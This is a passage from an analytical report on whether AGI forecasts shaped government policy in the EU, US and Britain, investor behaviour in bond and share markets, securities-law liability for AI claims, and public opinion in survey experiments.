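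In this case, officials did cite an expectation about AGI as one reason for a large investment. They also wanted European companies to compete with foreign ones and Europe to depend less on foreign technology, and they pointed to supply problems that the pandemic had exposed. Someone who expected models to keep improving for years without ever reaching AGI could have supported the gigafactories on those grounds. Von der Leyen had already announced the €20 billion facility in Paris in February, as part of a €200 billion investment initiative. The expectation of AGI may have helped officials defend the project's size, but there is little sign that the project depended on it.

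Some of the other costs that Shrishak and Birhane list have even less to do with AGI. The Commission's internal chatbot, GPT@EC, should cost about €7 million over three years, but it drafts and summarises documents, and its usefulness for that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Shrishak and Birhane also quote Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence for the first time. Wildberger offered no evidence for this, but it is a claim about present abilities rather than a forecast.

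The Commission's later actions also suggest that it was not planning around human-level reasoning in 2026. It had intended to publish the official call for gigafactories in the last quarter of 2025. In April 2026 the gigafactories were still "coming soon", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, although the number of smaller AI centres had grown from 13 to 19.

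People who take AGI seriously thought the Commission was doing too little about it. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) considered it plausible that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They quoted the speech and the plan as signs that officials had begun to assume AGI might come soon. But they found EU strategies too fragmented to deal with AGI and judged that governments had only a limited view of progress at the leading companies. They estimated that Europe hosted 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Their main recommendation was that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare. Such a report would have been an obvious early step if AGI forecasts had been steering EU policy, so the need to recommend one suggests they were not.

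### How the claim and the objection look now

Von der Leyen's "next year" was 2026, and AI did better that year than the scientists' letter suggested it would. In September, OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem, which very few people could hope to do. Von der Leyen was right, and even understated the progress, if she meant that AI would come close to people at difficult, well-defined reasoning. But her claim was premature if she meant reasoning about as well as people across ordinary work, since even Patel thinks current models learn poorly on the job.

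The evidence in November 2025 was already mixed. Negele and colleagues noted that the generation of models that won Olympiad gold in mathematics could miss a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo and could not reliably run a small vending machine business. The scientists had good reason to doubt that human-level AI was a year away, but less reason to call the sentence "inaccurate" before the year had begun, particularly since it referred only to approaching human reasoning.

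Their complaint about the Commission's methods has held up better. A public body that repeats company heads' forecasts without checking them will be wrong whenever the companies are, and it would have had no warning of an error in this case either. The Commission now has an *AI scientific panel*, which includes Bengio, and publishes the experts' declarations of interest.

### What American officials relied on

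No equivalent disclosure exists for the United States, but a former official has described what the White House thought. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein (2025) interviewed Ben Buchanan in March 2025, six weeks after Buchanan left his post as President Biden's special adviser on AI. Buchanan expected "extraordinarily capable" systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency. He said he was "decidedly not in a corporate position" when he saw "trend lines that looked very clear", and that the administration had tried to prepare the government and society.

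Buchanan was more cautious about AGI itself. He disliked the term and defined it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He said he didn't know whether such a system would quite exist within four years, but expected "something like that". Klein went further, telling listeners that the people predicting AGI within two to three years were right. Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, but objected in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* that Klein had spoken "with too much certainty".

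The interview is good evidence that a senior official expected rapid progress and thought policy should reflect it, but weaker evidence about particular decisions. Klein suggested that the controlling priority of American policy was to reach AGI before China, and Buchanan agreed that the United States had to keep its lead. But when Klein asked what would happen if China got there first, Buchanan chose what he called a narrow case, the use of AI for hacking and analysing intelligence. The United States collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and software that sorts them would be valuable long before AGI. Worries about hacking and intelligence could have justified much of the national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024, without any forecast of when AGI would arrive. Buchanan was also describing his own record after leaving office, when former officials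 have reason to present their decisions as farsighted.

Two weeks later, in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, accused policymakers of acting on a minority view. He relied on the AAAI survey, which asked about a method for reaching AGI, not when it would arrive. His better evidence came from the interview itself. He traced how Klein and Buchanan's definition of AGI changed as they talked, from AI that does "basically anything" a person can do at a computer to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio pointed out that the last definition could cover calculators and automated telephone switchboards. An official who moves between such definitions can defend a forecast with evidence for the weakest one, then use the forecast to justify preparing for the strongest.

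Salvaggio was right that few researchers expected AGI by 2028, but governments can reasonably prepare for events that most experts don't expect. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and governments routinely prepare for floods and epidemics that are less likely than that. It would be a mistake to treat a 10% chance as a certainty, but Salvaggio did not identify a decision that depended on doing so.

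Official texts mostly give reasons other than AGI forecasts for government decisions. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced new controls on exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of some leading AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented the controls as a way to protect national security while helping AI innovation. The summary of the bureau's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, called them necessary for national security and foreign policy.

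Rivalry with China would have been reason enough to restrict chips, and the US government began restricting them in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before most of the public forecasts discussed here. The control on model weights probably owes more to expectations about the future, because officials who thought AI was about to stall would have had less reason to impose it. Still, expecting AI to keep improving is a much weaker assumption than a date for AGI. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

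Some groups explicitly urged Washington to act on AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited forecasts of a weak form of AGI by 2026 and a strong form by 2030 in its advice to the government, *Developing an AI Action Plan*. The paper describes the strong form as including robots that could assemble a car from written instructions.

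Company heads also had direct access to the president. On January 21, 2025, the day after the inauguration, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told Trump at the White House that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Son was speaking at the launch of Stargate, a private project to build data centres. Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research* quotes the remark.

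These examples show how forecasts reach officials, through advisory bodies, think tanks and personal contact, but not what the officials did as a result. Trump, for example, would have had good reason to welcome a huge private investment on his second day in office even if Son had said nothing about AGI.

### Forecasts and existing systems in 2026

In 2026 it became harder to separate the effects of forecasts from those of existing AI systems. In the toughest American measure of the year, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company was able to restore on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called only for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and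 had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

Officials can act against a model because of what it can do now, without any view on when AGI will arrive. A forecast was therefore probably not the main cause of the June order, but outsiders can't be sure. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Forecasts may also have made officials quicker to see danger in existing models.

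Forecasts played a larger part in what the AI industry asked for. In mid-2026 Demis Hassabis wrote that AGI was only a few years away. He proposed an American-led standards body that would test and certify leading models and could order the whole industry to slow down, according to Capital Brief's *Future Tense*. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted to prepare for a change that had only partly happened. AI already wrote most of the leading companies' code, but people still directed the research.

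Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he set out what a law should contain:

- mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders
- independent evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one

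Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

Trump's position changed in the autumn. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4, he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

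The company heads' call for a slowdown, which came in the same month as Trump's "hoax" remark, could explain the change. So could OpenAI's Millennium Prize solution, published on September 8, or the congressional elections due in November. The OpenAI result alone had evidently not persuaded Trump, since he spoke of a hoax six days after it. Nothing he said publicly shows which of these mattered to him, and the task force's name shows only that he had adopted the industry's vocabulary. His statement of November 19 also suggests that his tone had changed more than his policy.

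Britain is a better example of a forecast reaching government decisions. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, but gave no date or probability. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said that in response Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain would also use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

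Burnham, a head of government, gave a forecast as his reason for decisions he announced in the same speech. It is less clear whether he would have acted without the forecast. In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill, so he was already under pressure to act. He put the international principles first and left the bill for later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is risky if the tipping point is near, because international agreements usually take longer than national laws.

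The June order bound a company within days, whereas Burnham's forecast led to a committee and a diplomatic goal. A government may find it easier to justify restricting a model it can test than a system that doesn't exist yet. But two cases from different countries can't establish a general rule. The legal powers also differed, since Commerce could use existing export controls, while Burnham would have needed Parliament to pass a law.

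### Distraction, company influence and delay

Critics say AGI forecasts draw officials' attention away from problems people already have. In *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, the ICCL accused von der Leyen of promoting hype instead of dealing with discrimination, invasions of privacy, and psychological and environmental harm. The AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that if US officials believe the race to AGI has its own momentum, they have an excuse to do nothing about present systems. It thinks both the Biden and Trump administrations went further and used public money, executive power and a lack of regulation to help American companies win. Salvaggio says some experts accept rising energy use in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis, which postpones a decision governments could make now.

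Some of these harms are easy to document, but it is hard to show that AGI forecasts caused them. Shrishak and Birhane point to Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. In Dublin and neighbouring Meath, they used 48% in 2023. These figures illustrate the harm that further expansion might do, but they predate the Commission's plan and so don't show that the forecast has caused any. To show that forecasts distract from present harms, critics would need an example of officials dropping or weakening a measure against such a harm because they expected AGI soon. Neither the speech nor the Buchanan interview provides one.

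The concern about company influence has firmer support. The Commission named three company heads as sources for a statement by its president while it was responsible for regulating AI companies. In the United States, the heads of the leading companies predicted powerful AI and also proposed rules for it. Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by American brokerage firms and regulates them under government supervision. A similar body for AI could give the companies a large say in their own regulation. LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype* (2026) raises the broader worry that exaggerated claims about AI leave less room for the public to debate and control it.

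Sacks's charge against Amodei fits some parts of the plan better than others. Mandatory assessments and outside testing could favour Anthropic, because a large company can afford them more easily than a new competitor. Making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor would mostly restrict the leading ones, including Anthropic. Sacks also works for a president who opposes robust regulation, so he had his own reasons to discredit the proposal.

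The opposite danger is that governments start too late. In *AGI and Democracy*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal write that AI developers are explicitly trying to build AGI and expect to succeed in two to five years. They argue that by waiting for certainty, the public may lose the chance to decide whether and how AGI should be built. This argument assumes only that the developers might be right, and Lazar and Pascal note that even some of the most sceptical researchers don't rule out AGI this decade.

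Recent experience supports them on timing, since a government that had relied on the median researcher's 2024 forecast for mathematics would have been about 28 years late. But an early warning helps only if officials know how to act on it. Klein admitted that the United States was unprepared partly because "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare".

One way to reduce both dangers is to begin with measures worth taking whether or not AGI is near. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought policymakers and experts together in the US Capitol to look for such "no-regrets" actions. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes the meeting, which covered misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and the possible loss of human control. Participants also looked for warning signs that AI was becoming more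 general and autonomous.

Testing models before their release would be worth doing even if the chance of AGI by 2030 were only 5%, because the same tests can find a model that discriminates against job applicants and one that can break into a power grid. The case for investing €20 billion in data centres or halting AI training depends more on the forecast. The money is lost if the forecast proves wrong, and a halt would delay medical and scientific benefits as well as dangers. A government needs a probability to make decisions like these, and neither "already next year" nor "could be near" provides one.

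## How investors have responded to AI forecasts and releases

The prices of shares and long-term bonds depend on what buyers expect over many years, so economists have searched them for signs that investors expect AGI. It is harder to tell whether any public forecast has changed those prices.

### Why AGI should move interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that anyone who expects AGI soon should also expect high real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who think they will be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who think AI will kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings, and real rates rise.

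The standard formula is:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The term ρ (rho) measures impatience, which rises if people think they may not live to spend their savings. The term γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar to people falls as they get richer.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give an example of the formula in which γ is 1 and ρ is 1%. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the real rate is 2%. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the real rate is 31%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would raise the real rate by about five percentage points by increasing ρ, even with no extra growth.

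Greater uncertainty works the other way. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Under a common assumption about how growth varies, the formula becomes:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

V is the variance of growth, which measures how widely growth might differ from what people expect. Suppose people were certain of 1% growth and now expect 3%, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance is then 0.04, so if γ is 1, the last term subtracts two percentage points. The real rate stays at 2%, although expected growth has tripled.

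Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In a later paper, they found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates in data from dozens of countries. They also note that rates might not rise if, for example, people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as before.

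Economic models can give opposite results for how transformative AI affects interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that belief in transformative AI could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough. A year later, Maresca published a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In this model, the gains can go mainly to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds become worse off and save more. Maresca therefore advises caution in using bond yields to judge whether markets expect transformative AI.

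### What economists expect AI to do to growth

Low interest rates may also mean that investors expect very capable AI but don't think it will raise growth much. Many economists hold roughly that view.

For the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in the AI industry and 25 in AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone forecast US economic growth, first considering all possibilities and then assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly growth for the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

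| Group | 2030, all possibilities | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, all possibilities | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the AI experts' highest figure is far below the 30% growth in Chow and colleagues' example. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and the public gave it 18%. A 14% chance of one extra percentage point of growth raises expected growth by only 0.14 points. With γ at 1, the real interest rate would rise by the same amount, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary bond market movements.

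The experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of investors, a convincing forecast of AGI by 2030 might change their decisions less than a convincing argument that AGI would double economic growth.

The survey has two main weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. It also ended in February 2026, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, so some respondents may since have raised their estimates of AI progress. The published growth forecasts combine AI company staff with policy researchers, so they don't show whether people in the industry are more optimistic than outside researchers.

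### Bond yields around model releases

Interest rates also depend on government borrowing, inflation and central banks. An event study partly separates out these influences by measuring how prices move around the date of a piece of news. The best-known one on AI is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which the economists Andrews and Farboodi first posted in July 2025 and revised in July 2026.

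The revised version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had tested some of the models early. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so investors were paying more for the same bonds. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary of the earlier version, wrongly states that bond prices fell.

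Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the result by picking random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measuring yields around them. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance would have produced a result this strong about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which most economists would consider too high to rule out chance.

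They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier for 17 releases, which counted as good news, and later for 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 good-news releases. They fell less around the other 13, and chance could easily explain that change.

This is puzzling, because yields should have risen after good news if investors thought it meant faster growth. Bad news should also have moved yields in the opposite direction from good news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases may not have been very bad. Even these releases raised the forecast on another Metaculus question, about the chance of human-level AI before 2040, by an average of half a percentage point.

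The 2025 version, then called *Pricing Transformative AI*, covered 15 release events in 2023 and 2024 and reported an average fall of more than 0.12 percentage points. In it, Andrews and Farboodi gave a gloomier interpretation, concluding that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or thought extinction or extreme abundance less likely, or both. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that fear of job losses might explain this, but said she and Andrews had no specific evidence for it.

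In the 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi treat lower growth expectations as only one possible explanation for the fall in yields. Their original model would imply that the 30 releases together cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which they admit may seem surprisingly large. In other models they discuss, good news about AI lowers yields even though investors expect faster growth. For example, if most of the gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income, those households may buy more safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, but they still conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

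Kung, Lustig and Paron offered another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). They argued that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending doesn't. By official budget estimates, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. The economists calculate that the same amount of extra growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points, though a later passage in the article puts the fall at about 1 point.

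If this were the main reason for the falls, the cost of insuring US debt against default should also have changed around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of five-year insurance. The argument also assumes that Congress would not use the extra revenue to cut taxes, which it did in the early 2000s.

The measured effect also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many more open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, for a sample of 24 closed models and 23 open ones. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

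Investors may think that closed models will enrich a few companies while open ones spread the gains more widely. But the rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts closer and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the main result of the 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open, their results were similar to their original ones. Neither study can settle the question with a few dozen releases, many of them only days apart.

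Share prices are even harder to interpret, because AGI could raise a company's profits, destroy its business or raise the rate at which investors discount its future earnings. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures a company's exposure to AI by how closely its shares move with AI stocks. The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by more than usual around model releases, but much of their advantage built up gradually over the whole period.

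All of these studies measure reactions to products, not predictions. A bank can try a new model on its own work the day it comes out, but it can't test Sam Altman's statement that AGI is near. The Metaculus data don't isolate the effect of forecasts either, because forecasters and bond traders may both be reacting to the same release. To measure that effect, researchers would need dates on which an influential person unexpectedly changed a public timeline and no important product appeared. Such dates may be rare, because company heads often repeat their forecasts.

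### A scenario and a fall in share prices

In February 2026, a fictional scenario about AI seemed to move market prices. Citrini Research, a little-known firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) on Sunday, February 22, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI. Those workers then spend less, so companies earn less and replace more workers to protect their profits. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its October 2026 peak. The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", and the memo gives no probability for it.

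The S&P 500 fell 1.04% the next day, and software shares fell 3.82% (Edwards, 2026, *With his tariff plan in tatters*). IBM fell 13% in its worst day since 2000. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone all fell at least 6%, and Uber, Mastercard and Visa fell at least 4% (Vlastelica and Ford, *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years*).

Investors had other news to react to that day:

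- The Supreme Court had ruled President Trump's main tariffs illegal, and Trump was threatening new ones.
- Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers.
- Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, warned of bankruptcies among software companies.

Anthropic's announcement, which concerned an existing product, explains the fall in IBM's shares better than Citrini's scenario does. The tariff news may explain much of the fall in the index, but not why shares in the food delivery company DoorDash and several card companies fell so much further than the market. Citrini had called DoorDash the "poster child" for businesses that AI would undercut, and had described American Express as the hardest hit of the card companies. The falls in these companies' shares are therefore the best evidence that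 the scenario itself affected share prices.

It may have done so only because investors were already nervous. For weeks they had been selling shares in companies that looked vulnerable to AI, and Citrini gave them a list of more such companies. The Financial Times, which Edwards quotes, described "an expensive market that is looking for an excuse to fall".

Some of the losses reversed on Tuesday, when the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, IBM gained 3%, and the travel company Expedia gained 5% after losing 7% on Monday, according to Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said he did not expect AI to cause a rapid rise in unemployment. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal blaming "ignorance of macro fundamentals", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday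 essay*.

The episode is only partly relevant to AGI forecasts. Citrini described what would happen to jobs and profits at named companies, so investors knew which shares to sell. A bare statement that AGI will arrive in 2028 gives them much less to act on.

### AGI in fundraising and contracts

AI companies have used the prospect of AGI to raise money. OpenAI announced its $40 billion fundraising round in March 2025 under the title *New funding to build towards AGI*. It has also warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it is hard to know what role money will play after AGI. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained. That forecast gave investors a reason to invest before waiting for evidence.

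These documents show what the companies thought would persuade investors, but not what actually persuaded them. Someone who expected OpenAI's sales to grow tenfold could have invested without believing in AGI. To isolate the effect of the AGI forecasts, researchers would need investors' records from the time, or a comparison with similar companies that raised money without making such forecasts.

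Under OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI had direct financial consequences. Microsoft's rights did not extend to technology that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to object. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI.

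They changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total. If OpenAI declares AGI by the end of 2026, as Altman told Time it would, the declaration will no longer end those payments, but it may still help OpenAI attract customers, staff and investors.

### Warnings about share prices

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. It said markets were exposed if expectations about AI's impact became less optimistic. The European Central Bank gave a similar warning the following month. Both banks were concerned that so many investors had paid prices that only made sense if AI did very well, though neither was forecasting when AGI would arrive.

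By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had already passed the superforecasters' forecast for the end of the year. This growth supports some of the optimism, but it doesn't show that the share prices were right, because chips, electricity and staff can cost companies more than they earn from sales. The central banks' warnings gave no probability or date, so neither a crash nor several calm years would prove them right or wrong.

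A fall in AI shares would also affect people who don't own them. According to Edwards, Goldman Sachs estimated in February 2026 that a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter would reduce US growth that year by about half a percentage point, because consumers would spend less and businesses would lose confidence.

### The law on misleading investors

American law treats predictions more leniently than claims about the present. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies and their executives from many investor lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", which include revenue forecasts and plans for future products. The protection applies if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement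 was false.

An executive of a listed company who sincerely predicts AGI by 2028 faces little risk from shareholder lawsuits, even if the reasoning behind the prediction is poor. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders over Elon Musk's statements about self-driving cars, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans.

The protection doesn't cover false statements about what a product can do now, even when a company mixes them with a forecast. It also doesn't apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public, or to private companies that don't file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It covers only private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring its own cases over forecasts.

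In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a company selling shares may be liable even for an honest opinion if it leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion and the omission misleads buyers. By that reasoning, a company that told buyers of its shares that it expected AGI within two years could be liable if it hid internal tests showing that its progress had stalled.

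The best-known enforcement cases over false AI claims have been about existing products. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

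Investors who sue over a false statement must also show that it caused their losses. The consulting firm Brattle explains in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) why this is difficult when one company's AI news moves other companies' shares. Shares of the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic announced a tool for legal work. If one of those publishers had admitted the same day that it had exaggerated its own AI products, shareholders suing it would have needed to separate the losses caused by the admission from those caused by Anthropic's announcement.

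## What experiments and surveys show about public belief and trust

Investors show what they think of a forecast by buying or selling. Most other people who hear that AGI is near don't trade on it, so researchers have to ask them what they believe. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask them questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts are the likely cause.

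### Giving people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether an AI timeline changes public opinion. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how much they worried about losing work, and rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

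Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of government action.

The abstract gives no effect sizes, and UC Merced's own account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), calls the increase in concern "modest". The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. With about 610 people in each group, a comparison of two groups on an evenly split yes-or-no question has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. If the 2026 text had raised support for a basic income from 50% to 53%, Menon and Zhang would probably have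 missed it, though they would very probably have noticed a rise to 60%.

The reported results don't clearly show that any date worried people more than another. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 text caused more worry about job loss than the 2026 text. UC Merced makes the narrower claim that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly, which could be true even if the two texts had the same effect. Suppose, for illustration, that worry rose by 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) after the 2060 text and by 0.09 after the 2026 text. In a sample this size, only the larger rise would differ significantly from the control group, but the gap between the two texts could easily be chance. UC Merced also contradicts its own claim by saying elsewhere that shorter timelines made people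 slightly more anxious.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. This is a guess, since they did not test how a forecast's credibility affects people's reactions. But it is plausible, because anyone who read the 2026 text had to imagine AI replacing nurses and teachers in less than three years.

The guess fits an older finding about why voters undervalue policies whose benefits come late. In *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found experimentally that the main reason was uncertainty about whether the benefits would ever arrive, with little sign of impatience. If the same is true of AI, an earlier predicted date should raise support for preparing only when it also makes the event seem more certain. A date that people find absurdly early could make the event seem less certain and so lower support.

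Employment had not changed much by late 2026, so the people who were unmoved by the 2026 text were right. But they had read only one short text about unnamed experts. Someone who hears the same forecast for years from company heads, journalists and a prime minister may react differently.

### Describing what AI would do

People respond more when a text describes consequences. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and described both possibilities. The descriptions of these texts mention no arrival date,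 so the experiment is evidence about responses to forecasts of AI's effects, not to timelines.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

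The balanced statement increased demand for government intervention by more than half as much as the pessimistic one did. So a politician who admits not knowing how AI will affect jobs can apparently still persuade some people that government should act.

The statements had less effect on which policies people wanted. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. People who wanted intervention did not necessarily act on that view. About 45% of the control group said they would sign a petition on the subject, and the optimistic and balanced statements lowered that share by around three percentage points. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed one.

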